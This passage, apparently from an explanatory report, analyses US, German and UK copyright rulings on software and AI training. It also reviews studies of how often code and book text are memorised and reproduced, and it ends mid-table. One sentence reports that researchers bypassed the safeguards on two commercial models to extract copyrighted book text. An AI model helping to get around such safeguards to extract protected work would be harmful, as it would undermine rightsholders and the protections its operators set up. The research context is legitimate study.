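He also disputed Breyer's distinction between the two kinds of code. He argued that declarations convey more to programmers, who read them but never see the implementing code. Books also contain unprotected ideas, such as plots and chapters, he added, and a theatre may not copy a rival's Broadway script to entice away actors who have spent time learning it. The theatre example is a good answer to Breyer's point about learning, but it fits phones less well, because audiences pay to hear a script and hardly anyone buys a phone for the names of its methods.

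Thomas regarded market harm as the most important factor, and he gave figures that Breyer left out. Amazon had paid to put Java in its Kindle devices, but it negotiated a 97.5% discount once Android was available for free. Samsung's contract with Oracle fell from $40 million to about $1 million. Google replied only that Amazon had licensed a smaller edition of Java. Thomas thought this made no difference, since both editions contained the code Google copied. He also thought it didn't matter whether Sun could have built a successful phone, because Oracle could have licensed its declarations to others, just as a novelist who can't make films can still sell the film rights.

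These figures show that Android hurt Oracle badly, but not how much of the harm came from Google's copying from the 37 packages. Google gave Android away, and a free platform with its own declarations might also have attracted Amazon and Samsung. The majority cannot easily rely on this argument, because Breyer accepted that Google might have found it prohibitively hard to attract programmers without Oracle's declarations. The more those declarations contributed to Android's success, the more of Oracle's loss resulted from the copying. The majority can avoid this conclusion only by saying that income from programmers' habits does not belong to the copyright owner, which is a choice about what copyright should reward.

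Thomas, in dissent, thought the fear that Oracle's copyright would lock up future programming was speculative. Apple and Microsoft had written their own declarations for their phone systems. The lawsuit covered only versions of Android released up to November 2014, which ran on about 7.7% of active devices, although Oracle had kept the right to sue over others. A court could also have awarded Oracle money and left Google in control of Android.

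Thomas's broadest objection was that treating copying as transformative whenever it helps people create new products "eviscerates copyright". That definition, he argued, would cover a studio that films a novel without permission and an author who writes a book with a pirated copy of Microsoft Word. He considered a work that serves the same purpose in a new setting to be a derivative work, which only the copyright owner may authorise. To judge how much Google had copied, he compared the 11,500 lines, which filled about 600 printed pages, with the declaring code alone, because that was the part that had drawn programmers to Java.

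The Word example goes too far. Breyer relied on the new product together with the limited copying and Google's own implementing code, and the pirate has neither of the last two. But Thomas was right that creating a new product can't be enough by itself, since nearly every commercial copier does so. In a footnote, he said he would treat the decision as a precedent for declaring code only, because the majority's reasoning would endanger so much that the law had long protected.

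### Changing one fact at a time

Breyer tied his conclusion closely to what Google had done, which was to take only what programmers needed "to put their accrued talents to work in a new and transformative program". Most people who use a coding assistant will differ from Google in at least one of these respects.

If Google had copied the implementing code as well, the nature of the work would no longer have helped it. Breyer's argument on that factor depended on implementing code "which is copyrightable but was not copied". Google's purpose would also have been harder to defend, because its own implementing code was a large part of what made Android new. In *Interfaces and Interoperability After Google v. Oracle*, Mark Lemley and Pamela Samuelson, law professors who support free interfaces, describe a long-standing norm among programmers that anyone may reimplement an interface but must write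 their own implementation. The majority drew almost the same line. A memorised function that an assistant inserts into a program will usually include its body, which is implementing code. `rangeCheck` was also implementing code, and Google's only defence for copying it was that the amount was too small to count.

Copying a whole program would most affect the fair use factor that covers the amount taken. Breyer counted in Google's favour the "several million lines that Google did not copy", and a defendant who copied everything would have no such lines. The market factor would shift too, because he accepted that a commercial copy of an entire work may well replace the original. *Apple v. Franklin* (1983) shows how a court might respond. Apple had sold more than 400,000 Apple II computers, and Franklin had sold fewer than 1,000 computers. Franklin installed copies of Apple's operating system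 so that its machines would run programs written for the Apple II. The Third Circuit held that compatibility was a commercial aim that did not excuse the copying, and thought a court should order Franklin to stop. Even Lemley and Samuelson call what Franklin did illegal, since it had not tried to write its own operating system.

Copying a whole program to study it can be fair use. Breyer cited two Ninth Circuit cases, *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), as examples of fair use in software. In the second, Connectix copied the software of Sony's PlayStation to learn how it worked, then wrote a new program that ran PlayStation games on ordinary computers. A developer could rely on these cases after having an AI assistant read a whole program to learn what it does and then write something new. They help much less if the finished product still contains the original author's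 expression, as a close translation into another programming language may.

Fair use is harder to establish when the copy competes with the original, starting with the market factor. Breyer reasoned that the jury could have seen Android and Java as "operating in two distinct markets". The Federal Circuit had found direct competition on the same evidence, so this part of the decision was close even for Google. A product that runs on the same machines and sells to the same customers could not rely on that reasoning. Its case on the purpose factor would also be weaker, because Breyer stressed that phones were a "distinct and different computing environment". But competition alone would probably not defeat the defence. Connectix let people play PlayStation games without the console, and the Ninth Circuit still found its copying fair. Breyer also wrote that reimplementing interfaces helps creative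 new code reach the market. A competitor that copies only the interface and writes the rest itself therefore has a respectable argument, though a weaker one than Google's.

The fourth change removes the programmers' skills, which weakens Google's case on nearly every factor. Breyer gave the declarations less weight because much of their value came from the users who had learned them. He excused the amount Google copied because "programmers had already learned to work with" Java's system, and he discounted Oracle's lost income for the same reason. Suppose an assistant reproduces the function names and internal layout of a private program that only its owner's staff have worked on. Nobody outside has learned them, so the copying only saves the copier some effort. Copying a new interface with few users would be nearly as hard to defend.

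AI coding assistants could weaken the fair use argument even for popular interfaces. Breyer relied on the cost and difficulty of producing other APIs that programmers would like as much. If an assistant can write fluent code for an interface its user has never seen, a copyright owner can argue that programmers are no longer locked in to the interface they already know.

The last difference is that Google's engineers decided which packages a phone needed, whereas a user whose assistant inserts a memorised function has not chosen to copy it and may not know that there is an original. This makes the fair use argument weaker on the purpose factor, and therefore on the amount factor, because an accidental match has no purpose that could justify the amount copied. The function does the same job in the new program as it did in the original, and the user has written no new implementing code for it.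 These facts weaken the reply that the law is concerned with the purpose of the use, and that the function now belongs to a new program.

Breyer's doubts about whether bad faith matters make it harder for an owner to use a guilty motive against a user, but they do not help a user who copied innocently. In 2018 the Federal Circuit, following Ninth Circuit law, held that good faith cannot count in favour of fair use. The user has a better argument that one function is a tiny part of the original and that its owner has no market for it. But the market argument has a weakness, because courts consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread, and an assistant may give the same function to thousands of people.

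### Narrow and broad readings

Many lawyers read the decision as a ruling on interfaces. The law firm Proskauer's *Landmark Fair Use Victory at the Supreme Court in Software Case* (2021) calls it "narrowly drawn, yet significant", and The TMCA's *Google v. Oracle* raises the possibility that it is narrower than it seems, because the Court described what Google copied as a "user interface". Ochoa notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle* that the question before the justices defined a software interface as lines of code that let developers operate prewritten libraries. Few functions that an AI assistant might reproduce would fit that description. Breyer also wrote that he was not changing the Court's earlier fair use cases, including those about "knockoff" products.

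Others take the decision as guidance for functional code in general, or for fair use as a whole. Breyer gave them some support by writing that fair use can separate the expressive from the functional features of a program wherever the two are mixed. He also quoted a brief in which Microsoft defended the "reasonable fair use of functional code". The Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the holding as relatively narrow in form but suggests that it may affect art, music and television. infoDOCKET's *Google v. Oracle Takeaways for Software Preservation, Cultural Heritage, and Fair Use* (2021) encourages libraries and archives to rely on the decision when they preserve old software. It also advises courts not to define the purpose of a use too simply, as Breyer thought the Federal Circuit had done. Companies that copy text to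 train AI systems have an interest in the same argument.

Although the ruling was narrow, Mossoff argues in *Declaring Computer Code Uncopyrightable with a Creative Fair Use Analysis* that the majority in effect removed copyright from declaring code. He connects this to a 1970 article in which Breyer, then a Harvard professor, opposed copyright for computer programs at that time. Lemley and Samuelson approve of the result but would have preferred the Court to rule explicitly that interfaces are unprotected, because a developer who depends on fair use can't be sure of winning. They suggest that the Court chose fair use because the copier in most earlier cases wanted full compatibility, whereas many Android programs did not run on other Java platforms.

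The narrow reading fits the opinion better. In explaining why the nature of the work favoured Google, Breyer repeatedly contrasted declaring code with "many other programs", with implementing code as his main example. A defendant who copied implementing code could cite his general remarks about function, but most of his reasons for ruling in Google's favour would not apply.

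## Thomson Reuters v. Ross and other rulings on AI and copying

Google copied Java's declarations so that programmers could keep using them, whereas a company that trains an AI model copies entire works and usually hopes the model won't reproduce any of them. An American appeals court decided for the first time whether this kind of copying can be fair use in September 2026, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The case concerned a legal search engine, but the trial judge had to explain why *Google v. Oracle* did not protect it.

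Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service. Its editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion, and file them under a numbered index of topics. Nobody owns the opinions themselves. Ross Intelligence, a start-up founded by three computer science students from the University of Toronto, wanted to answer lawyers' questions with passages from about ten million opinions. It asked for a licence to Westlaw's content, but Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

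Ross then bought training material from LegalEase, a company that produced about 25,000 memos. Each memo paired a legal question with four to six passages from opinions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The memo writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions, although LegalEase had told them not to simply paste the headnotes in. The "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's software therefore learned which passages answer which questions partly from the work of Westlaw's editors, but it never showed customers a headnote. Ross closed the service in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, as Brinsa recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026).

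### Why the trial judge set Google v. Oracle aside

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, left most of the case to a jury in 2023 but changed his mind before the trial began. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2025), he held on summary judgment that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. Summary judgment decides a point without a trial when no reasonable jury could disagree.

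To determine whether the headnotes had been copied, Bibas compared each of 2,830 memo questions with the matching headnote and the matching opinion. If a question resembled the headnote more than the opinion, the likeness could not have come from the opinion. The same comparison would work for code. If an assistant's function shares details with the owner's version that no textbook version has, the match probably did not come from a textbook. Bibas added that the less protectable expression a work contains, the closer a copy has to be to infringe, which would help someone accused of copying very functional code.

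Ross had a better argument on fair use. It had turned the headnotes into numerical data for its software, so the copying was intermediate, meaning it was a step toward a product that did not contain the copied text. Courts had excused intermediate copying of software before. In *Sega v. Accolade*, the game company Accolade took apart Sega's game cartridges to learn what a game needed to run on Sega's console, and then wrote its own games. Connectix did much the same with the PlayStation's software.

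Bibas thought these cases, along with *Google v. Oracle*, did not help Ross. They were about computer programs, which almost always serve a function, and he did not think their reasoning always applied to written words. He also thought the copying in them was necessary. Accolade and Connectix could reach the unprotected ideas in the software only by copying it, and Google had copied what programs need in order "to speak to each other". Ross did not need to copy, because it could have read the opinions and written its own questions, or paid LegalEase to do so.

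The point about necessity fits Sega and Connectix better than it fits Google. Google did not need to copy Java's declarations to reach any hidden ideas, and phones would have worked just as well with other names. Justice Breyer excused the copying largely because programmers had already learned those names. Bibas came closer to this reasoning in discussing market harm, when he noted that the Java API was valuable because its users were used to it; Ross's users did not have to learn Westlaw's headnotes.

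If the copied material is code, the developer of a coding assistant can easily answer Bibas's first objection, but necessity is harder to show. Accolade had to copy compiled games to find out how they worked, whereas anyone can read published source code. The developer would have to argue instead that a model cannot learn to program without copying programs. That may well be true, but the courts in Sega and Connectix did not decide whether that kind of necessity is enough.

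### What Warhol changed

After setting the software cases aside, Bibas relied on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023, two years after *Google v. Oracle*. In 1984 the magazine *Vanity Fair* paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 so that Andy Warhol could base one illustration on her portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol made a series of pictures from the portrait. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed another picture from the series to the magazine publisher Condé Nast for $10,000, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had transformed the photograph by giving it a new meaning.

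Many lower courts had treated a new meaning or message as enough to make a use transformative. The justices rejected this approach by seven votes to two. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion focused on the purpose of the particular use. The foundation had licensed a portrait of Prince to illustrate a magazine story about him, and Goldsmith's photograph served the same purpose. When the two uses have the same or a very similar purpose and the new one is commercial, the first fair use factor will probably weigh against the copier, unless the copier has another justification.

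Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, cited *Google v. Oracle* in Warhol's favour because Breyer had suggested that a painting could make fair use of an advertising logo. The majority replied that the 2021 decision had not made every innovative use transformative, and stressed that Google had used the code in a different computing environment. Justice Thomas, who had complained in 2021 that Breyer's approach left too little to the owners of derivative works, joined the majority in *Warhol*. *Google v. Oracle* is still good law, but after *Warhol* a defendant is unlikely to succeed just by showing that the copying helped to make something new, because it also needs a reason for using that particular work.

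Ross had copied the headnotes to make it easier to build a rival to Westlaw, so Judge Bibas counted the purpose of the use against it. He also found that the copying harmed the markets for legal research services and for data to train legal AI. Thomson Reuters did not need to have sold its headnotes as training data, he reasoned, because harm to a potential market was enough.

Ross won the other two factors. The headnotes were not very creative, and Bibas measured the amount copied by what Ross had made available to the public, which included no headnotes. A company whose assistant prints out a memorised function would not benefit from that measure.

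### The Third Circuit's decision

Three judges of the Third Circuit affirmed the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". On appeal, Ross did not contest that LegalEase had copied the headnotes or that Ross was responsible for LegalEase's actions. The judges therefore did not have to decide when a company is responsible for its supplier's copying, a question that would interest any firm that ships code from another company's assistant.

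The judges found the headnotes original because Westlaw's editors had to decide which point each one would cover and how much background it needed, usually in no more than 800 characters. On fair use, the Third Circuit accepted that training an AI program was arguably a slightly different use of the headnotes, but called it "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). Ross had trained the program for its own research service, which it advertised by direct comparison with Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

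Ross's program only returned passages that judges had already written, unlike generative AI, which writes new text or code. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the Third Circuit stressed this difference, and that copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost at once. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) sides with copyright owners, whom Madigan's employer, the Copyright Alliance, represents.

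The worry is reasonable for a developer whose product does the same job as the works it was trained on, but less so for the developer of a general coding assistant. Most of the programs in the assistant's training data are things such as games, databases and web pages, and few of their owners sell coding tools. Their complaint would be that the assistant helps other people write competing programs, which was not at issue in Ross.

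Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied the merger rule, because an accurate summary of a legal rule often has to stay close to the court's own words. Bibas had rejected this argument because there are many ways to state a point of law, much as the Federal Circuit reasoned in 2014 that Sun could have named its methods differently. If courts apply the same low standard to code, most functions of more than trivial length will qualify for copyright, and defendants will have to rely on filtration or fair use.

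The decision binds the federal trial courts of Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Judges in California, where many AI companies are based, may find it persuasive but need not follow it.

### Two California rulings on books

Two federal judges in San Francisco had already ruled for developers of generative AI in June 2025. One was William Alsup, who had presided over *Oracle v. Google*. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a central library and trained its models on some of them.

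Alsup judged each use of the books separately. He held that the training was fair use, finding it extremely transformative because Anthropic had used the books to build a model that could write something different. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because it only replaced paper with a more convenient format. But he held that Anthropic had no right to fill a permanent library with pirated copies, even if it might later use some of them for training. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated books.

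The authors argued that Claude had memorised their work, and Alsup assumed for his ruling that a model could reproduce it. He still found the training lawful because the authors did not claim that any infringing text had reached a user. Anthropic had placed software between the model and its users to filter out such text, which Alsup compared to Google's limits on how much of a scanned book its search service would show. He wrote that the authors would have had a different case if users had received infringing copies.

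Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled on a suit by thirteen authors whose books Meta had taken from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. He also found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he disagreed sharply with Alsup about market harm. Alsup had compared authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because one person with a language model can produce a huge number of competing works with very little effort.

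Chhabria considered three kinds of harm. The plaintiffs had not shown that Llama could replace their books by reproducing them, since even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than about 50 words from any one book. They also could not count the fees Meta might have paid for a training licence, for the reason Breyer had given about Oracle's lost fees. Alsup agreed with Chhabria on this point, but Bibas did not. The third kind was dilution, in which large numbers of AI-written works reduce sales of human-written ones. Chhabria thought this argument would often defeat fair use, but the plaintiffs had offered no real evidence for it. He limited his ruling to the thirteen plaintiffs.

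| Factor | *Ross* (Bibas) | *Bartz*, copies used for training (Alsup) | *Kadrey* (Chhabria) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Against fair use | For | For |
| Nature of the copyrighted work | For | Against | Against |
| Amount taken | For | For | For |
| Effect on the market | Against | For | For, because of weak evidence |

Neither California case involved functional code, so both developers won without the arguments about interfaces that had helped Google. If the plaintiffs had been programmers, the nature of the work would probably have favoured the developers too. The outcome on dilution is harder to predict. The owner of a small commercial library might show that customers now ask an assistant for the same feature instead of buying the library. But a court would have to decide whether the owner lost those sales because the assistant used the owner's expression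 or because it supplied an unprotected function, and Chhabria's theory does not clearly separate the two.

### Does a model contain a copy?

Alsup could assume that Claude had memorised the books because he thought the use was fair either way. Courts in Munich and London have had to consider what a trained model contains.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, in whole or in large part, in reply to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the models themselves contained copies. It reasoned that although the lyrics existed only as numerical weights spread through the model, a user could get them out with a plain question, and the texts were too long and distinctive for the match to be an accident. German law, following a European directive, allows copying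 for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The court held that this exception covers copies made to prepare for the analysis, but not a lasting copy inside the model, which interferes with the songwriters' ability to exploit their work.

The Munich judges also held that the replies infringed copyright. They held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data and built the models, while the users had only asked for the lyrics. OpenAI disagreed with the judgment, which was open to appeal.

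A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled largely against Getty Images, a picture agency, in its suit against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty had dropped its main claim, which concerned training, because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about copied outputs, after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. The remaining copyright claim relied on a rule against importing an "infringing copy" into the country. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

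Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that something intangible, such as a file, could be an infringing copy. But she held that the model was not one, because it had never stored or reproduced Getty's photographs. Training had only changed its weights. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this question.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. In the Munich case the model reproduced the lyrics almost word for word, whereas Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion's weights stored its photographs. An English court could reach a different result for a model shown to recite a work. A US court might also treat such a model as a copy, since the Copyright Act defines copies as objects in which a work is fixed "by any method" and from which it can be reproduced with the aid of a machine. That definition fits a model that recites a function on request at least as well as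 it fits a compressed file.

If a model contains copies of code, anyone who distributes its weights may also be distributing those copies. This matters most for open-weight models, because users run them on their own and can leave out the kind of filter that Alsup relied on in *Bartz*. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers has more control over the model's output.

### What follows for code

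If a court held that training an assistant on Tim Davis's sparse matrix function was fair use, and the assistant then wrote the function out for a customer who sold it in a product, the reply and the product would each contain a new copy. The reasoning in *Bartz* does not excuse either copy, because Alsup found it transformative to use books to teach a model to write. After *Warhol*, a court should consider the purpose of the customer's use separately, and Davis's function would be serving its original purpose.

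The customer is in a weaker position than the developer because it did not train the model. The Munich ruling made OpenAI responsible for the replies, but it would not protect a customer who sells the code, because a company that publishes copied code makes and distributes copies of its own. If Davis can prove infringement and the company has no defence of its own, the company is liable even if the training was lawful.

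Unlawful training does not make every output unlawful either. Ross infringed even though its customers received only text from public court opinions. If a court finds that an AI developer broke the law by training on private source code, the developer may owe damages, but a customer whose assistant wrote an ordinary sorting function has not copied anything that belongs to the plaintiff.

When an assistant rewrites a rival's source code, how the developer obtained that code may also matter. *Sega* and *Connectix* might excuse the copy that the assistant reads, but in *Bartz*, Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library as a separate wrong even though he found the training fair. The owner of leaked source code would likely cite that part of *Bartz* against someone who stored the code for general use.

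Alsup and Chhabria both ruled in cases where the authors had no copied output to show. Programmers may be able to produce such evidence, since some of their code is short, popular and easy to prompt for, as Davis found with Copilot. Some programmers have already sued over what Copilot produces. Against a copyright owner who can show copied output, the developer's victory in *Bartz* would be a weak defence.

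## Experiments on how often models reproduce code

Since 2021, researchers have tested how easily a programmer could get a coding model to produce the kind of copied output that the plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* lacked. Their results range from copying in less than one per cent of suggestions to copying of nearly all the text of a generated program, largely because they tested different models and measured different things.

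### How the tests work

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) distinguishes memorisation, when a model's weights store text, from extraction, when the model outputs it. Some memorised text is never extracted, so a failed extraction does not prove that the model holds no copy. A user who ships an assistant's code has to worry about extraction, but the Munich court also held OpenAI liable for what its models stored.

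In the standard test, researchers take 100 tokens (words, word fragments and symbols) from the training data, give the model the first 50, and compare the next 50 it writes with the original. Most studies count only exact matches, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Many also make the model choose the most likely token at every step. This makes the test repeatable, but the test then misses text that the model writes out only some of the time.

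An exact match repeats the continuation token for token. An approximate match allows small differences, such as a renamed variable or a missing comment, and researchers score it with a measure of overlap. One common measure, BLEU, counts the runs of one to four tokens that two texts share and gives identical texts a score of 1. A functional match may look quite different but gives the same results when run.

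The example below simplifies a payment calculator from Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. The model sees the first line and has to write the rest:

```python
def final_price(price, method):
    CASH = 0.10    # discount for cash
    CARD = 0.05    # discount for cards
    FEE = 0.20     # surcharge for paying in instalments
    prices = {1: price * (1 - CASH), 2: price * (1 - CARD),
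              3: price, 4: price * (1 + FEE)}
    return prices[method]
```

An exact match would repeat these lines unchanged. An approximate match might look like this version, which is invented for illustration:

```python
def final_price(price, method):
    CASH_OFF = 0.10
    CARD_OFF = 0.05
    EXTRA = 0.20
    prices = {1: price * (1 - CASH_OFF), 2: price * (1 - CARD_OFF),
              3: price, 4: price * (1 + EXTRA)}
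    return prices[method]
```

The functional match simplifies what one of the tested models actually wrote:

```python
def final_price(price, method):
    if method == 1:
        return price * 0.9
    if method == 2:
        return price * 0.95
    if method == 3:
        return price
    if method == 4:
        return price * 1.2
    raise KeyError(method)
```

All three charge the same prices. The model's actual code had a BLEU score of only 0.26 against the original but behaved identically on every test input. An earlier version of the model, which had not trained on this data, got two of the discounts wrong and left out the surcharge, so the later model is unlikely to have guessed the rates.

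Comparisons like this matter because a model can produce matching text without having memorized it. A capable model told to repeat a sentence will do so even if the sentence wasn't in its training data, so *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues for also testing every model on similar text from outside its training data. Coincidental matches are especially likely in code. In *DevOps-Gym* (2026), a 50-token test on files from software projects found matches for 10% of the snippets even in the cleanest projects, because many programmers use the same standard commands and settings.

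Short matches are even weaker evidence. Cooper puts the minimum for a sound claim at 50 tokens, or about 37 words of English, and criticises a 2026 paper that reported 85–90% recall of some books after counting runs of only five words. Prospective plaintiffs had asked Cooper about that paper because they wanted to cite it. A programmer's evidence would have the same weakness if it consisted of many scattered one-line matches.

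### What Copilot's early users found

In July 2021, days after GitHub released a preview of Copilot, the programmer Armin Ronacher posted a recording of it completing a function from the 1999 video game *Quake III Arena*. The function estimates one divided by the square root of a number, using a trick that was much faster than ordinary arithmetic on computers of the time. Copilot reproduced the trick's constant, `0x5f3759df`, and the original comments, including one with a swear word. It then added the text of a licence other than the GPL, which the game's makers had used when they released the source. Programmers have pasted this function into countless projects and web pages, so it was much more likely to be memorised than most code.

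GitHub published a study in which Albert Ziegler, who worked on Copilot, examined about 450,000 Python suggestions made to GitHub employees in 2021. He found 41 clear recitations of training code, or roughly one for every ten weeks that one person used the tool. Most of the recited passages appeared in ten or more training files. GitHub's public estimate of the copying rate rose from 0.1% of suggestions to about 1% by the time Tim Davis complained in 2022. The company had changed what it counted, so the increase does not show that Copilot had begun to copy more.

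Davis's prompt also helped Copilot by ending in `cs_`, the prefix for function names in his library, CSparse. He had in effect typed the opening of his own file, as a researcher testing for copying would. Many other projects include copies of CSparse, so the training data probably contained the function many times.

GitHub's percentages cover suggestions in ordinary use, while academic studies usually report the share of selected training passages that a model completes when given their openings. Neither figure can be converted into the other. A model that completes 1% of the test passages might copy far less often in daily work, because few users type the exact opening of someone else's file. It might also copy more often, if its users mostly ask for popular functions it has memorised.

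Weiwei Xu and three colleagues built the benchmark LiCoEval (2024) to test whether models name the right licence when their output closely matches open-source code. They worked out how similar two pieces of code must be to rule out independent creation, then applied that standard to the output of 14 models. Even for the best models, 0.88% to 2.01% of the output was strikingly similar to existing code. Most models failed to give accurate licence information, especially for copyleft code, so asking an assistant where a function came from is a poor safeguard.

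### Copied logic in different words

Meeus and colleagues looked for memorised logic that a text comparison would miss. They used four models whose training data is public: two sizes of OLMo 3, StarCoder and CrystalCoder. For each model, they used one version from before a late stage of training and one from after it. From the data used in that stage, they took functions of 10 to 50 lines in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go, and kept those with logic that an owner might want to protect, such as business rules.

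Both versions of the model received the line that names the function and some of the code before it, then wrote the rest. Claude Code then wrote ten test inputs for each function, ran the original and both continuations on them, and compared the results. A function counted as functionally memorised if the later version gave the same results as the original on at least 80% of the inputs, the earlier version did not, and the text had a BLEU score below 0.75.

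Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met this definition, depending on the model and the programming language. The largest model, with 32 billion adjustable weights, had the highest rates, at 3.4% for C and Rust and about half that for Java and Go. A further 0.3–1.0% were memorised nearly word for word. A text comparison would have missed 92% of the functions that behaved like the original. Two-thirds of the functions whose text matched did not behave the same, for example because only the comments and routine lines agreed.

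These results raise more concern under trade secret law than under copyright. A program that computes the same prices with different code copies a rule, and section 102(b) leaves rules free for anyone to use. But if a company's private pricing code entered a training set, an assistant could give the rates to a rival without reproducing a single line of the original. The functions in this experiment came from public collections, so the models revealed no secrets.

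The data on duplicates support the same conclusion. Python functions that the largest model reproduced nearly word for word had an average of 4.8 close textual copies in the training data, compared with 0.2 for functions it did not reproduce. Functions that it reproduced only in behaviour had few textual copies, but about 83 other functions had a similar meaning, compared with 14. Developers routinely delete textual duplicates before training, which would leave most of these similar functions in place. But any one programmer would also find it hard to claim such common logic.

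Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that some of the measured effect may come from better programming skill, because the later version of each model had trained on much more code than just the functions under test. They also selected functions with distinctive logic, so their rates do not apply to code in general.

### Familiar exercises

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested for memorisation indirectly, without access to the training data. Rewording an exercise should noticeably lower the performance of a model that has memorised it, but not of one that understands it. They called the benefit of having seen the material before the "memorization advantage". They gave eight open models 19 public sets of programming tasks, reworded the instructions or renamed the variables in five increasing degrees, and recorded the sharpest drop in performance from one degree to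 the next.

Most models scored below 0.4 on writing code. A score near zero means that rewording hardly mattered. StarCoder reached about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, which suggests that it had seen them. Scores were lowest for summarising code and higher for writing tests. They were surprisingly low on two collections that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data. CVEFixes, a set of security repairs, scored below 0.1, and Defects4J, a set of Java bugs, scored 0.2–0.4.

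Those low scores may mean that the models learned general lessons from the repairs, or that they saw so many copies of each repair that renaming a few variables no longer hurt their performance. A high score is ambiguous too, because a model that knows little about a subject also does worse when the wording changes. The method can help researchers decide which tests to distrust, but it does not measure copying, and a copyright owner could do little with it in court.

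### Licence texts and differential privacy

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025) examines which kinds of code snippet models memorise. The researchers collected 25 popular Python projects that were newer than any of their models, gave six open models extra training on the files, and took 3,000 passages of 100 tokens from those files. They gave the models the first half of each passage and five attempts to complete the rest. They excluded passages that the models could already complete before the extra training.

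Licence texts were by far the most often memorised, although they made up only 0.7% of the passages (about 20). Frequent and repetitive passages were the easiest to memorise, and licences are both. Among the passages of code, lines that load other libraries were memorised most often. Control flow, meaning the conditions and loops that determine what a program does next, was also often memorised, but mostly as approximate matches.

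The result is a problem for anyone who relies on the licence text above generated code to identify that code's licence. A model can reproduce the MIT licence from memory and attach it to a function that came from somewhere else, much as Copilot did with the *Quake* function.

Catal and colleagues then repeated the training with differential privacy, which caps how much each example can change the model's weights and adds random noise to the total change from each batch. As a result, the finished model would be almost the same if any one snippet had been missing. A number called epsilon sets the strictness, and a lower epsilon means more noise.

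Even the mildest setting, an epsilon of 10, cut the memorisation of licences by about 70% and nearly eliminated it for lines that load libraries. Memorisation of control flow fell by only about 20%. The models solved about as many programming problems as before on a standard set of 164 and on a set of 45 drawn from the new projects. At the two stricter settings, they became slightly worse at predicting unseen code. Training time and energy use did not change significantly.

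These results are encouraging for a company that wants to train a small model on its own code, but they do not show that the remedy would work for a leading assistant. The models had at most 13 billion weights, and differential privacy applied only to the last step of training, on about 1,300 files, so it could not remove anything the models had memorised earlier. The test of quality used only 45 problems, so a modest loss would be hard to detect. Differential privacy also protects each training example separately, so its guarantee is weaker for popular code, such as a function that appears in a thousand files.

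### From whole books to whole programs

A user who asks for an entire program could receive far more of someone else's work than a single function. The clearest evidence that a commercial model can reproduce such long text comes from novels. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on thirteen books in 2025, giving them at most the opening lines of each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, counting only near-identical passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0% before it refused to continue, so its result reveals little about how much more it had stored. The researchers had to bypass the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1 to obtain the text.

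Most of the other attempts recovered less than a tenth of a book. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training ended, and none of the four could continue it. Models seem to recite text at this length only when the work appears many times in their training data.

Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) came closest to the same test for software in *E2E-SWE*. They described what each of 186 public projects, with a median length of 7,360 lines, should do and had 13 models build each program from the description alone, without internet access. They then split each generated program into overlapping windows of 12 tokens and measured how many of these also occurred in the original project.

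| Model | Highest overlap in any program | Programs above 50% | Programs above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 24 | 8 |
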